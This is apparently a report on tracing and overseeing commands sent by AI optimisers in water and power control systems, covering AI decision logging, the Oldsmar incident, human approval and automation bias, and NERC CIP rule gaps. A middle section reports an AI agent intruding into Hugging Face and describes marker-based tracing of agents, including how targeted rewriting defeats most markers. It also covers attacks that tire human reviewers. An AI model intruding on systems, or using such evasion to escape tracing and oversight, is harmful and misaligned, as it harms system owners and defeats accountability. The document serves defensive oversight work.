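| Command | 82%, sent by svc-opt from the optimiser's server, accepted at 02:10:04 |
| Equipment response | 1,188 revolutions per minute and 3.2 bar at the 02:11 poll |

The model proposed 88% here and the pump received 82%. An investigator who had only the list of proposals would find no match for the log line and might wrongly conclude that the model played no part in the command. The limits explain the difference. The optimiser could add no more than 25 revolutions per minute in one step, so it cut the model's proposed increase from 111 to 24. The command alone therefore understates the change the model proposed.

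The 02:10 command could not have burst the main if the pump had jammed and stayed at 1,165, no matter who sent it. Yet the equipment response is easy to leave out because the command seems to imply it.

Different systems hold these fields, so the utility needs a way to join them. It could number each proposal and have the optimiser send that number with its write request, so that the SCADA server stores it with the command. Otherwise an investigator has to match entries by time and rely on the systems' clocks agreeing.

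It also matters who can alter the record. CISA advises operators to collect logs centrally, away from the systems that produce them, to protect them from tampering. This is sensible even with an honest vendor, because vendor staff who administer the optimiser's server can edit the list of proposals that would show whether their own session caused the change.

### A separate identity for AI

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to keep part of this record by logging AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis, under an identity distinct from "any typical machine or user identifiers". A user identifier might be the shift operator's login, and a machine identifier might be the name of a server or an ordinary service account.

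The provision bars the optimiser from sending commands under the operator's login, which would make a model's choice look like a human decision. It also bars the optimiser from sharing svc-opt with a leak detector and a few scripts, because its choices would then look like ordinary automation. One-click acceptance needs particular care, because a design that sends the accepted value under the operator's login leaves no trace of the model on the SCADA server. The entry should show both that the optimiser proposed the speed and that the operator accepted it.

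The agencies do not specify how to create the separate identity. If the utility only renamed the account svc-opt-ai, anyone who used the stored password would appear in the log as the AI, and an investigator might never look for a person. Giving each running copy of the optimiser its own credential would be better, with the SCADA server recording the copy and version with every command. The server should take the identity from the credential it has checked, because another program could write the optimiser's name in a message.

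There is little common practice to follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

The guidance's example of a read-only maintenance system includes an audit trail of timestamps, inputs and outputs. It does not cover commands or limits, because such a system sends no commands. A utility that copied the example for an optimiser with write access could at best trace a command to the software. The logging provision does not require the name of the person who authorised the AI to act, and giving the software its own identity does not identify that person.

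### Oldsmar, 2021

A Florida case that involved no AI shows how long the cause of one command can remain in dispute. On 5 February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setting at the Oldsmar water treatment plant jumped from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, is a caustic chemical that treatment plants use to control acidity.

According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, an employee reportedly saw someone log in to the plant's system remotely at about 8 a.m. and thought little of it because colleagues often did so. At 1:30 p.m. that day, an employee saw the lye setting rise and changed it back. Staff corrected the setting before the SCADA software had raised an alarm, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, which passed on a report by the FBI and other agencies.

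According to the Massachusetts notice, plant staff used several computers connected to the SCADA system, all with the same password for remote access and apparently without a firewall. The notice also states that the intruders came in through TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer from elsewhere, but CyberScoop reports that investigators never confirmed this.

Officials at first described the event as an attack. The county sheriff announced it three days later, though Fortune (2021) reported him saying it was still unclear how the hacker got in. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), issued on 11 February, stated that "unidentified cyber actors" had gained access to the SCADA system. ProPublica reported that the mayor told the city council on 16 February, "We were breached, there's no question."

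Two years later the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, told a conference that there had been no attack. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports that he called it a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. The Tampa Bay Times (2023) quotes his account that FBI officials' prevailing theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident while "banging on his keyboard". Braithwaite said detectives had learned that a consultant had remote access to five computers and assumed that someone had used it to attack the plant.

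WaterISAC had raised the possibility of a typing error early on, which would explain the odd number. An operator who typed 110 without deleting the two zeros of the old value, 100, would have entered 11,000.

Staff error is plausible, but nobody has publicly established it. When the Tampa Bay Times asked about Braithwaite's remarks, the FBI replied only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, which is weaker than finding that an employee did it. Braithwaite was reporting what others had told him about an event that had embarrassed the city he managed. The sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its investigation was still open. A later version of CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* includes a paragraph that begins with the unidentified actors and ends with the FBI's inability to confirm an intrusion.

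The public accounts do not describe the plant's logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether better logs would have established what happened. The shared password must have made that harder to establish. WaterISAC's *Even the Basics are Critical for Critical Infrastructure* reported a belief that the session that changed the dose had used that password. If so, even a perfect record of the login would have been consistent with an employee, the consultant or a stranger. If someone instead made the change at a keyboard inside the plant, there was no remote session to find.

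### Tracing agents to the accounts behind them

Investigators at Oldsmar could examine the plant's own computers, but when an AI agent acts on another organisation's systems, the victim and the model's supplier each hold only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites an intrusion that year into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in an evaluation it was running. It became clear that the attacker was OpenAI's agent only when the two investigations were connected.

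The researchers propose a way to make that connection quickly, for agents that use a model on a vendor's servers:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read it.
3. It asks the vendor to search its logs for the marker, within a short period around that time. The period allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
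4. The vendor finds the matching sessions, each of which belongs to a customer account.

The simplest marker is a unique code, such as an invented reference number in a support message. When the agent's operator was not trying to evade detection, the vendor's search found every code the researchers had placed in a conversation or a server response. Codes on web pages sometimes never reached the model because another program had summarised the page first.

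An operator who wants to hide can remove anything that looks like a code, so the researchers also tested markers based on meaning. They secretly chose five properties, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, from a longer list and rewrote the content to include them. They then used a classifier to look for sessions with at least three or four of the five. The tests used synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises.

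| Setting | Properties needed | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of possible properties and altered each one it found. This defeated most of the markers in conversations, which are short and contain each property in only a few places.

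The false matches limit what the method can prove. If 1,000 unrelated web sessions were active during the search period, a search with a 10.6% false-match rate would return about 106 of them along with the right one. Requiring all five properties would cut that to about 20, but the search would then find only 86.3% of marked pages. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a shortlist for people to review. They also acknowledge that the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

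Little of this would help with the 02:10 command. The method depends on a vendor's logs of calls to its model and excludes models that an operator runs on its own machines. An optimiser on a closed control network makes no outside calls. A marker for it would also have to be a false reading, which could change a pump's speed. Even a successful search would identify only a customer account. The utility already knows that the account is svc-opt and that the optimiser is its own, but it still needs to know who authorised the command.

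Matching two sets of records by their content still applies. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input can serve as a marker if it is unique within the search period. The 90 readings from the 02:09 poll are almost certainly unique, so an engineer could find the right run by searching the optimiser's records for that exact set, even if the clocks differ. The full method might also suit an office assistant that sends alarm descriptions to a language model in the cloud, where a harmless code in the text would serve as the marker.

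### What a complete log leaves unexplained

Suppose the utility has all seven fields for 02:10, and a rerun of version 4.2 gives 88% again. This confirms that the proposal came from the model, but does not explain why the model produced 88%.

An engineer could change one reading at a time to see which ones mattered. Suppose pressure was unusually low at station 14 and flow was unusually high at station 15. If either reading is changed to normal, the model still proposes a speed of 88%, but if both are, it proposes 80%. Either reading alone was enough to raise the speed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither had any effect. The engineer could test combinations instead, but 90 readings form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 groups of three. A computer can work through them, but the output would be a long table that an operator would struggle to use as a reason.

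CISA and its partners distinguish explainability, which concerns the reasoning behind one decision, from transparency, which concerns how the system as a whole works. They encourage operators to try tools for both, but say it is "an open question" whether these techniques would be adequate in operational technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that developers of general-purpose AI can monitor a model's inputs, internal computations and outputs, but that the methods have substantial limitations.

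CISA suggests that operators request documentation of how an AI system reached its outputs. If a language model writes this documentation, it may not describe the computation that produced the command, even if it reads fluently. The utility should keep it, but as a record of what the operator read before accepting the recommendation.

The engineer who approved automatic changes on 9 March should separately explain why 25 revolutions per minute every five minutes was safe for a main of that age, and which tests supported the figure. Doing so does not require understanding the model's parameters. The engineer knew the answers at the time, or should have, and could have recorded them with the approval.

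## When a person approves each command

The control engineer's approval of 9 March covered thousands of later commands. A utility that wants tighter control can require the operator on shift to accept each proposal before it takes effect. This is the most common remedy for commands that nobody ordered, and it puts a person's name beside each entry in the log. But the name shows only that someone pressed "accept", which a person can do without deciding whether the command should be issued.

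At station 14, where the pressure gauge is stuck, the optimiser proposes another 20 revolutions per minute, and a conscientious operator checks the SCADA screen before accepting. The screen shows low pressure, so the increase looks right. But the screen and the optimiser both got that reading from the stuck gauge, so the check couldn't reveal the fault. The operator could have compared the reading with the pressure at the next station. An acceptance is a real decision only if the operator had time to look, evidence beyond the reading behind the proposal, and the authority to refuse.

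The refusal also has to hold when the optimiser runs again five minutes later. The optimiser may propose the same increase, or it may raise the speeds of the neighbouring pumps to get the same pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way.

A reviewer who checks each proposal carefully can still miss their combined effect. The stuck gauge led to 12 small increases in an hour. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), approving an AI agent's actions one at a time cannot reveal such a problem, and a full log reveals it only to reviewers willing to reconstruct the sequence. One of the paper's remedies is to show the reviewer the combined effect, so the water utility's screen might read "+20 now, +160 in the past 40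 minutes".

### Three hours of review in every hour

An operator who reads a proposal, opens the station's screen, compares the pressure with a neighbouring station's and clicks might take 30 seconds. The optimiser makes 360 proposals an hour:

360 × 30 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 3 hours

Three operators could barely keep up, even if they did nothing else and never paused. The utility would need 72 hours of review a day, or nine eight-hour shifts. An operator working alone would have ten seconds for each proposal and no time for alarms, phone calls or the rest of the network.

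If nine in ten proposals leave the speed unchanged, the utility could show operators only the other 36. Reviewing those would take 18 minutes an hour, which one person can manage on a quiet night. But a proposal to change nothing can also be wrong. If a gauge sticks at a normal reading while the real pressure falls, the optimiser will propose leaving the pump speed unchanged, and the operator will not see that proposal.

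The 18 minutes are also an average. A power cut can change conditions at every station at once, and the optimiser may then propose 30 changes in a single run. Reviewing them takes 15 minutes, but the next run starts in five minutes.

### Automation bias and lost awareness

People tend to check less carefully when a machine has already given them an answer, which is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not detect it, as could happen with the gauge stuck at a normal reading. In a commission error, they follow a wrong recommendation, as could happen with the gauge stuck at a low reading.

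The design of the screen can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an operator can accept the optimiser's speed with one click but must enter a reason and a replacement value to refuse it, the screen makes wrong speeds harder to correct than to approve.

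Approving proposals can also erode situational awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with failures, but their skills fade without the routine work. She added that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check that decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, no operator can rebalance 30 pump stations against the price of electricity in 30 seconds, though an experienced one might notice that a pump is running fast for three in the morning. After months of sensible proposals, even that operator could gradually stop checking each one before approving it.

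Removing operators from the decision can also slow their response when the software misses a problem. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than the other students, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, though both groups resolved about the same number.

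That modestly supports keeping a person involved, but the same experiment suggests that overwork could cancel the benefit. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. The size of this effect is uncertain because an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found no effect of workload.

### Consent fatigue

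In its 2026 post on AI agents, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack on two-step logins, in which an intruder who has a stolen password sends prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. Agents that ask too often likewise train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST concludes that approval then undermines the accountability it was meant to provide. At the water utility, the log would show who approved a command and when, even though that person had not considered whether it should run.

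*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Companies that sell agents may benefit if customers conclude that fewer approvals are needed, so this admission may partly serve their interests. The same document cites work by Google DeepMind, which anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

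Evidence from users of software agents supports the warning. Before testing an alternative to ordinary permission prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing an agent's actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

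*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A control-room screen can have the same fault. "Write 82 to station 14 speed" is accurate, but an operator can more easily judge "raise pressure in the old mains by 0.1 bar".

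These people were mostly approving actions on computers, where a mistake might delete a folder. A collection of problem reports also cannot show how often review succeeds. Control-room operators have formal training and supervisors, and the utility can omit the "Always Allow" option. But anyone would find it hard to stay patient with a program that sends 360 requests an hour.

### Experiments with wrong advice

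Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 psychology students to steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions. A decision aid recommended a direction, and the students then had eight seconds to respond, slightly less than a lone operator would have for each of the optimiser's proposals. The aid was wrong on 4 of the 32 occasions when the ship had to turn. Students followed the wrong advice 68% of the time and the right advice 72% of the time, so they were almost as likely to follow the advice when it was wrong.

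In a second experiment, 56 students did somewhat better, following wrong advice about 57% of the time and right advice 75% of the time. Some of them saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this made no significant difference. Oddly, students who rejected wrong advice passed much closer to the other ship than those who followed it (about 21 pixels compared with more than 55), even though advice counted as wrong if it scored worse on a mixture of safety, efficiency and navigation rules. Rejecting bad advice evidently helps only if the person has a better alternative.

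Training reduces the problem but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
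|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies find much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it occurred in roughly 7% of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but seemed to pull the pathologists' answers closer to wrong suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants completed an identification task and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was below 10% in both samples.

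These studies count cases differently, so 7% and 68% do not measure quite the same thing. Part of the gap is probably due to when people saw the AI's suggestion. A pathologist who has already reached an assessment can compare the suggestion with it, whereas a student who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. The utility could therefore ask operators what they would do at a station before showing them the optimiser's answer. This would be impractical for 360 proposals an hour but feasible for five large changes a night.

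### From students to trained operators

Trained operators will probably do better than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, and three studies that found bias under such conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Five of the studies with bias recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. However, the radiologists were experts doing familiar work, so the utility should not assume that experience is enough to prevent bias.

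The aids in these experiments were wrong more often than a utility would probably tolerate, which makes the comparison harder. The ship aid was wrong on an eighth of its turn recommendations in the first experiment and a quarter in the second, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later images. An operator whose optimiser is wrong once in a thousand proposals will see long runs of good ones and may stop expecting errors. The laboratory figures could therefore understate operators' skill and overstate their vigilance.

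Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to the utility's setting but mostly address other questions. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle faults at a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. They report that the recommendations lowered perceived workload and improved situational awareness. This is evidence that advice can help operators, but it does not show how often they would catch bad advice.

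In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulator of the same kind of plant. Among other things, they compared groups with and without a system that filtered out non-critical alarms. In the hardest scenario, which produced a flood of alarms, the group with the filter made significantly fewer errors. In the two easier scenarios, the error rates did not differ significantly. If the result carries over to approvals, sending operators fewer proposals would help most during the most difficult incidents.

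*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for testing professional power-grid operators on a simulated grid. The researchers recorded completion times, answers to a trust questionnaire and variations in heart rate, which can indicate mental workload. They also scored how much the operator changed on the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits. The pilot had one participant, so it tested the method but provides little evidence about operators.

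### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the operator accepts all 12 increases at station 14 and the main then bursts. The log contains the operator's name 12 times, but not the names of the manager who assigned one person to review 360 proposals an hour or the engineer who designed a screen that doesn't show the neighbouring station's pressure.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had limited control over the system. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that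 the signal to close had been sent. Operators misread the state of the reactor, and many accounts of the accident focus on their error.

Elish relies on case histories, which cannot show how often investigators blame the wrong person. But requiring approval for each command creates the conditions Elish describes, because it adds an operator's name at the last step and may add very little control. The utility could even be worse off than with an entry that accurately names svc-opt, because an investigator who finds an operator's name may stop looking for the people who set up the arrangement.

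People in control rooms do stop bad commands. At Oldsmar, an employee saw the lye setting jump more than a hundredfold and put it back before the software raised an alarm. Such a large change was easy to notice for someone who was watching and knew the normal value, and the employee could reverse it immediately. A drift of 20 revolutions per minute at a time is much harder to spot, but an operator with a few minutes, a second gauge and permission to refuse the command could catch that too.

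Holding people responsible can improve how well they check. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, reviews flight simulator experiments in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. People also did better after instructors told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so adding a second approver may achieve little.

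The choice operators are given also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers power-grid operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves them in full control. Having to choose between plans makes operators at least compare them, although they could easily get into the habit of always picking the top one.

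### Testing whether review is real

A utility can find out whether its operators are reviewing proposals or only accepting them, but the obvious measure, the refusal rate, is ambiguous. An operator who refuses nothing for a month may have stopped reading the proposals, or the proposals may all have been sound. A high rate can mislead too. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students rejected 28% of the correct turn recommendations and 32% of the incorrect ones. Their overall refusal rate of about 29% would have looked like healthy scepticism in a monthly report, although they could barely tell good advice from bad.

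The utility can tell these cases apart by occasionally inserting a seeded error, a proposal it knows to be wrong, and recording whether the operator refuses it. The acceptance screen must stop these proposals from reaching a pump even if the operator accepts them, and the log must label them so that investigators don't later mistake them for real ones. Operators should know that they will be tested but not when. If they catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, the measured rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The utility would need many months of results before drawing conclusions about any one operator.

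The errors also have to be obvious to anyone who checks carefully. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that grid operators can often resolve a problem in more than one way, which makes it hard to define a correct answer. A proposal to speed up a pump while crews are working on it is plainly wrong, but operators may simply disagree about one that uses slightly more electricity than another.

Review times are easier to collect. An operator who typically accepts a proposal two seconds after it appears cannot have opened the station's screen and compared two pressures. A long delay is weaker evidence, since the operator may have been doing something else. The SCADA server could also record which screens the operator opened before accepting. Amazu and colleagues extracted similar measures from their simulator's logs, including the number of displays opened and alarms acknowledged. They note that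 real plants often store records of manual interventions but rarely analyse them.

Finally, the utility can set and enforce a workload limit. If operators can spare 20 minutes an hour for review and each proposal takes 30 seconds, the limit is 40 proposals an hour. When more arrive, the pumps should stay at their current speeds, if that is safe, until a second operator can help. Automatically accepting the overflow would remove the check when the plant is least stable. The log should store the number of proposals waiting and the time the operator had for each, so that an investigator can see the workload of the person who approved a command. At 360 proposals an hour, nine times the limit, the utility must either hire more operators or let the optimiser make small changes within preset bounds without approval.

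## What North American electricity rules require

A company that lets an optimiser act without human approval still has to satisfy its regulators. In North America, the electricity sector has the most detailed binding rules on access to control systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them as numbered standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cyber security standards are labelled CIP, for Critical Infrastructure Protection. About 1,673 US organisations must comply with them, according to FERC (2026).

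None of these standards applies to water utilities, so the example here uses a power company instead. Suppose a transmission company buys a program that reduces line losses by adjusting voltage. Every five minutes the program chooses a voltage setpoint for each of 30 substations and sends it to the control system through a service account called svc-volt. The company gave the account write access on 3 March.

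### Covered systems and low-impact systems

The CIP standards protect the Bulk Electric System (BES), roughly the transmission network at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power plants connected to it. The BES excludes most local distribution. Within the BES, the standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. NERC calls these BES Cyber Systems. The server that runs the voltage optimiser would probably qualify, since it sends new setpoints every five minutes.

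The standards also cover some of distribution companies' equipment, including systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customers' demand "without human operator initiation". NERC therefore considered automatic commands when deciding which equipment to protect, but the access rules for that equipment mostly concern the people who can log in to it.

Companies classify their systems as high, medium or low impact according to the facilities they serve, as FERC (2026) explains in its order on the classification standard, CIP-002-8. A power plant's systems usually count as medium impact only if the plant has at least 1,500 megawatts at one site, so a 1,400-megawatt plant's systems are normally low impact.

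Low-impact status removes most of the duties that could help trace a command. The company doesn't have to inventory generic accounts, list the people who may use a shared login, record logins or keep a baseline of installed software. According to wording reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, it must identify each site that contains a low-impact system but doesn't have to list the systems themselves.

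FERC (2026) noted in Order No. 918 that most BES Cyber Systems are low impact. The same order approved CIP-003-11, a standard that will require companies to authenticate remote users of these systems, protect their credentials in transit and detect malicious communications. FERC was concerned about a coordinated attack on many small sites. A faulty model could have a similar effect without an attacker. If ten 400-megawatt plants use the same vendor's optimiser, one bad update could disrupt 4,000 megawatts of generation, even though each plant is low impact.

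At every impact level, CIP-003 requires each company to identify by name a CIP Senior Manager, who has overall responsibility for complying with the CIP standards. NERC says the standard's purpose is to "establish responsibility and accountability to protect BES Cyber Systems" against compromise. If the optimiser chooses a bad voltage without having been compromised, the manager may have complied with every CIP standard and owe no explanation.

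### Access rules written for people

NERC's *CIP-004-7*, in force since January 2024, deals with the risk from "individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems". It applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. Before a company gives someone electronic access, it must confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal records and provide training. It must repeat the training at least every 15 months and the background check every seven years. Contractors and vendors' staff need the same checks.

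The engineer who configures svc-volt goes through all of this, but the program that uses the account does not. NERC's criminal record check applies only to people, and none of the training topics are relevant to a voltage optimiser.

A company must have a process to authorise "electronic access" based on need. This requirement is not limited to people, so an auditor could reasonably apply it to the service account svc-volt. The quarterly check, however, covers only "individuals with active electronic access", each of whom must have an authorisation record. A company could leave svc-volt out of that check without clearly breaking the rule.

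The company must also verify, at least every 15 months, that all user accounts and their privileges are correct and necessary. This requirement is the most likely to lead the company to find an account that can write to 1,200 points but needs only 30. But it is unclear whether svc-volt is a "user account". NERC's example of suitable evidence is a record that privileges fit "the work function performed by people assigned to each account", and no people are assigned to svc-volt.

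CIP-004 also does not explicitly require an authorisation record to name the person who approved it. NERC suggests dated documentation as evidence. A form dated 3 March that states why the service account svc-volt needs write access might satisfy an auditor even if it does not name the person who decided the account needed it.

The rules on departures leave a smaller gap. When an employee or contractor leaves, the company must remove that person's remote access within 24 hours. For high-impact systems, it must also change the password of any shared account the person knew, normally within 30 days. CIP-004 sets no such deadline for medium-impact systems, so if the contractor who installed svc-volt on one of them leaves knowing its password, the company can keep using that password.

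### Account inventories and login records

NERC's *CIP-007-6* deals more directly with logins that aren't assigned to a specific person. It requires companies to inventory "default or other generic account types", but lets them do so by location or type of system. An entry such as "SCADA servers: vendor service accounts" could be enough, and an investigator would not find the name svc-volt in it.

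Companies must identify the individuals who have authorised access to each shared account. If two engineers and a contractor may log in as svc-volt, the company needs a list of three people. An investigator can use the list to decide whom to ask about a command at 02:10, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, sent it. NERC also explains that a company does not violate this requirement if a person stores, loses or improperly shares a password. A fourth person could therefore know the password while the list remains legally complete.

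Whether the company must make the list depends on how it classifies svc-volt. NERC's guidance describes a system account as one that runs services and adds that "No users have access to these accounts." That is how such an account should work, but anyone who copies the password out of a configuration file has access.

The password rules have a similar limit. A password for "interactive user access" must have at least eight characters, if the device allows it, and the company must change it at least every 15 months where technically feasible. A program that logs in by itself is not an interactive user, so the password for svc-volt can stay the same for years. NERC's guidance accepts that long, random application passwords may need changing only rarely. This is sensible protection against guessing, but it doesn't stop people who already know the password from using it.

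CIP-007 also requires companies to log at least successful logins, failed attempts to log in or gain access, and detected malicious code, where their systems are capable of it. It does not require them to log commands. For high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centres, companies must keep these logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible.

If svc-volt logged in on 3 March and stayed connected, the company is allowed to delete the login entry, the only record of the session the rule requires, in early June. By September, the company could have no record that svc-volt was connected and still have followed the logging rule exactly. NERC requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for three years, but for logging this means proof that they kept 90 days of logs, not the logs themselves.

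The guidance has a better suggestion, which is to consider an immediate alert for the "interactive login of system accounts". Such an alert could reveal a person at a keyboard using the password for svc-volt. But the alert is optional, and it would not help if the person ran a script that logged in the same way as the optimiser.

### Remote sessions without a person

CIP-005 governs connections across the electronic boundary around covered systems. Its strictest requirements apply to Interactive Remote Access, which means access by a person. Texas RE (2024), which monitors compliance with NERC standards in most of Texas, lists three of these requirements: the person must connect through an intermediate system, encrypt the session as far as that system, and use multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a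 phone.

NERC's glossary excludes communication between systems from Interactive Remote Access, for the practical reason that a program cannot read a login code from a phone. But the exclusion worried FERC ten years ago. In a blog post on the CIP standards, Alrich (2016) quoted FERC's warning that a machine-to-machine connection "may access a BES Cyber System without any access credentials" and over an unencrypted channel. FERC told NERC to make companies log and control all remote sessions that vendors start, whether a person or a machine is connecting.

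The current standard partly does this. Companies must be able to determine which vendor sessions are active, and to disable them. These sessions include "system-to-system remote access", in the wording reproduced by myctrl.tools' *CIP-005-7 2.4*. NERC has never been very clear about what this category covers. Its drafting team called "system to system" an undefined term in NERC's *CIP-005-7 Summary of Changes* (2020) and removed it from a new requirement for the systems that control access.

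CIP-005's requirements for svc-volt therefore depend on where the optimiser runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the company must be able to see and cut off its session, which gives the operator on shift a way to stop it. If it runs on the company's own office network, the session is not a vendor's, and the main control is the firewall. The company must record the reason for each firewall permission and block all other access, but the standard does not require it to name the person who accepted that reason. If the optimiser runs inside the boundary, its commands involve no remote access.

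### A model update that leaves the baseline unchanged

Controlling who can connect doesn't help much if the program behind the account changes. CIP-010, the standard for change control, requires companies to keep a baseline configuration of their high- and medium-impact systems. The baseline in CIP-010-4, the version that is still mandatory, has five parts:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
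- commercial and open-source software, with versions
- custom software
- network ports that are open
- security patches

A company must authorise and document any change from this baseline. The rule works well for ordinary software. If the vendor replaces version 4.2 of the optimiser with version 4.3, the baseline changes, and the company has to authorise the update.

A machine-learning model can change without such an update. Suppose the vendor retrains the model in September and delivers it as a file of numerical parameters, which version 4.2 of the program loads when it starts. The operating system, ports, patches and software version are the same, so unless the company has listed the parameter file separately, all five parts of the baseline are unchanged. Yet the optimiser may now choose 141 kilovolts in conditions where it used to choose 139.

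The same file would need authorisation if the vendor had numbered the release 4.3, or if the company treated the parameters as custom software. Whether anyone at the company has to approve a new model can therefore depend on how the vendor packages the update. Changes to the operating envelope may also not need authorisation. For example, raising the largest permitted step from 0.5 to 5 kilovolts is a settings change that may leave all five parts of the baseline unchanged.

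Even when CIP-010 applies, it requires the company to check security controls rather than the quality of the model's decisions. Before a change, the company must identify which controls under CIP-005 and CIP-007 the change could affect, and afterwards it must verify that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must normally also test the change beforehand for effects on those controls. A new model that opens no ports and weakens no passwords could pass every check and still choose bad voltages all winter. The engineer who signed the change record might never have been asked about the voltages.

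A company can close most of this gap itself by adding the model's version and operating limits to the baseline and testing both against past grid conditions. The standard permits these steps but does not require them, so an auditor cannot report a violation if a company omits them.

### Certified operators and their instructions

The CIP standards cover security, so a duty to put a person behind each command might seem more likely to appear in NERC's operating standards. One of these, PER-003, requires the organisations that run the grid in real time (reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators) to staff their operating positions with certified System Operators. NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an individual at a control centre, so the optimiser cannot be certified as one.

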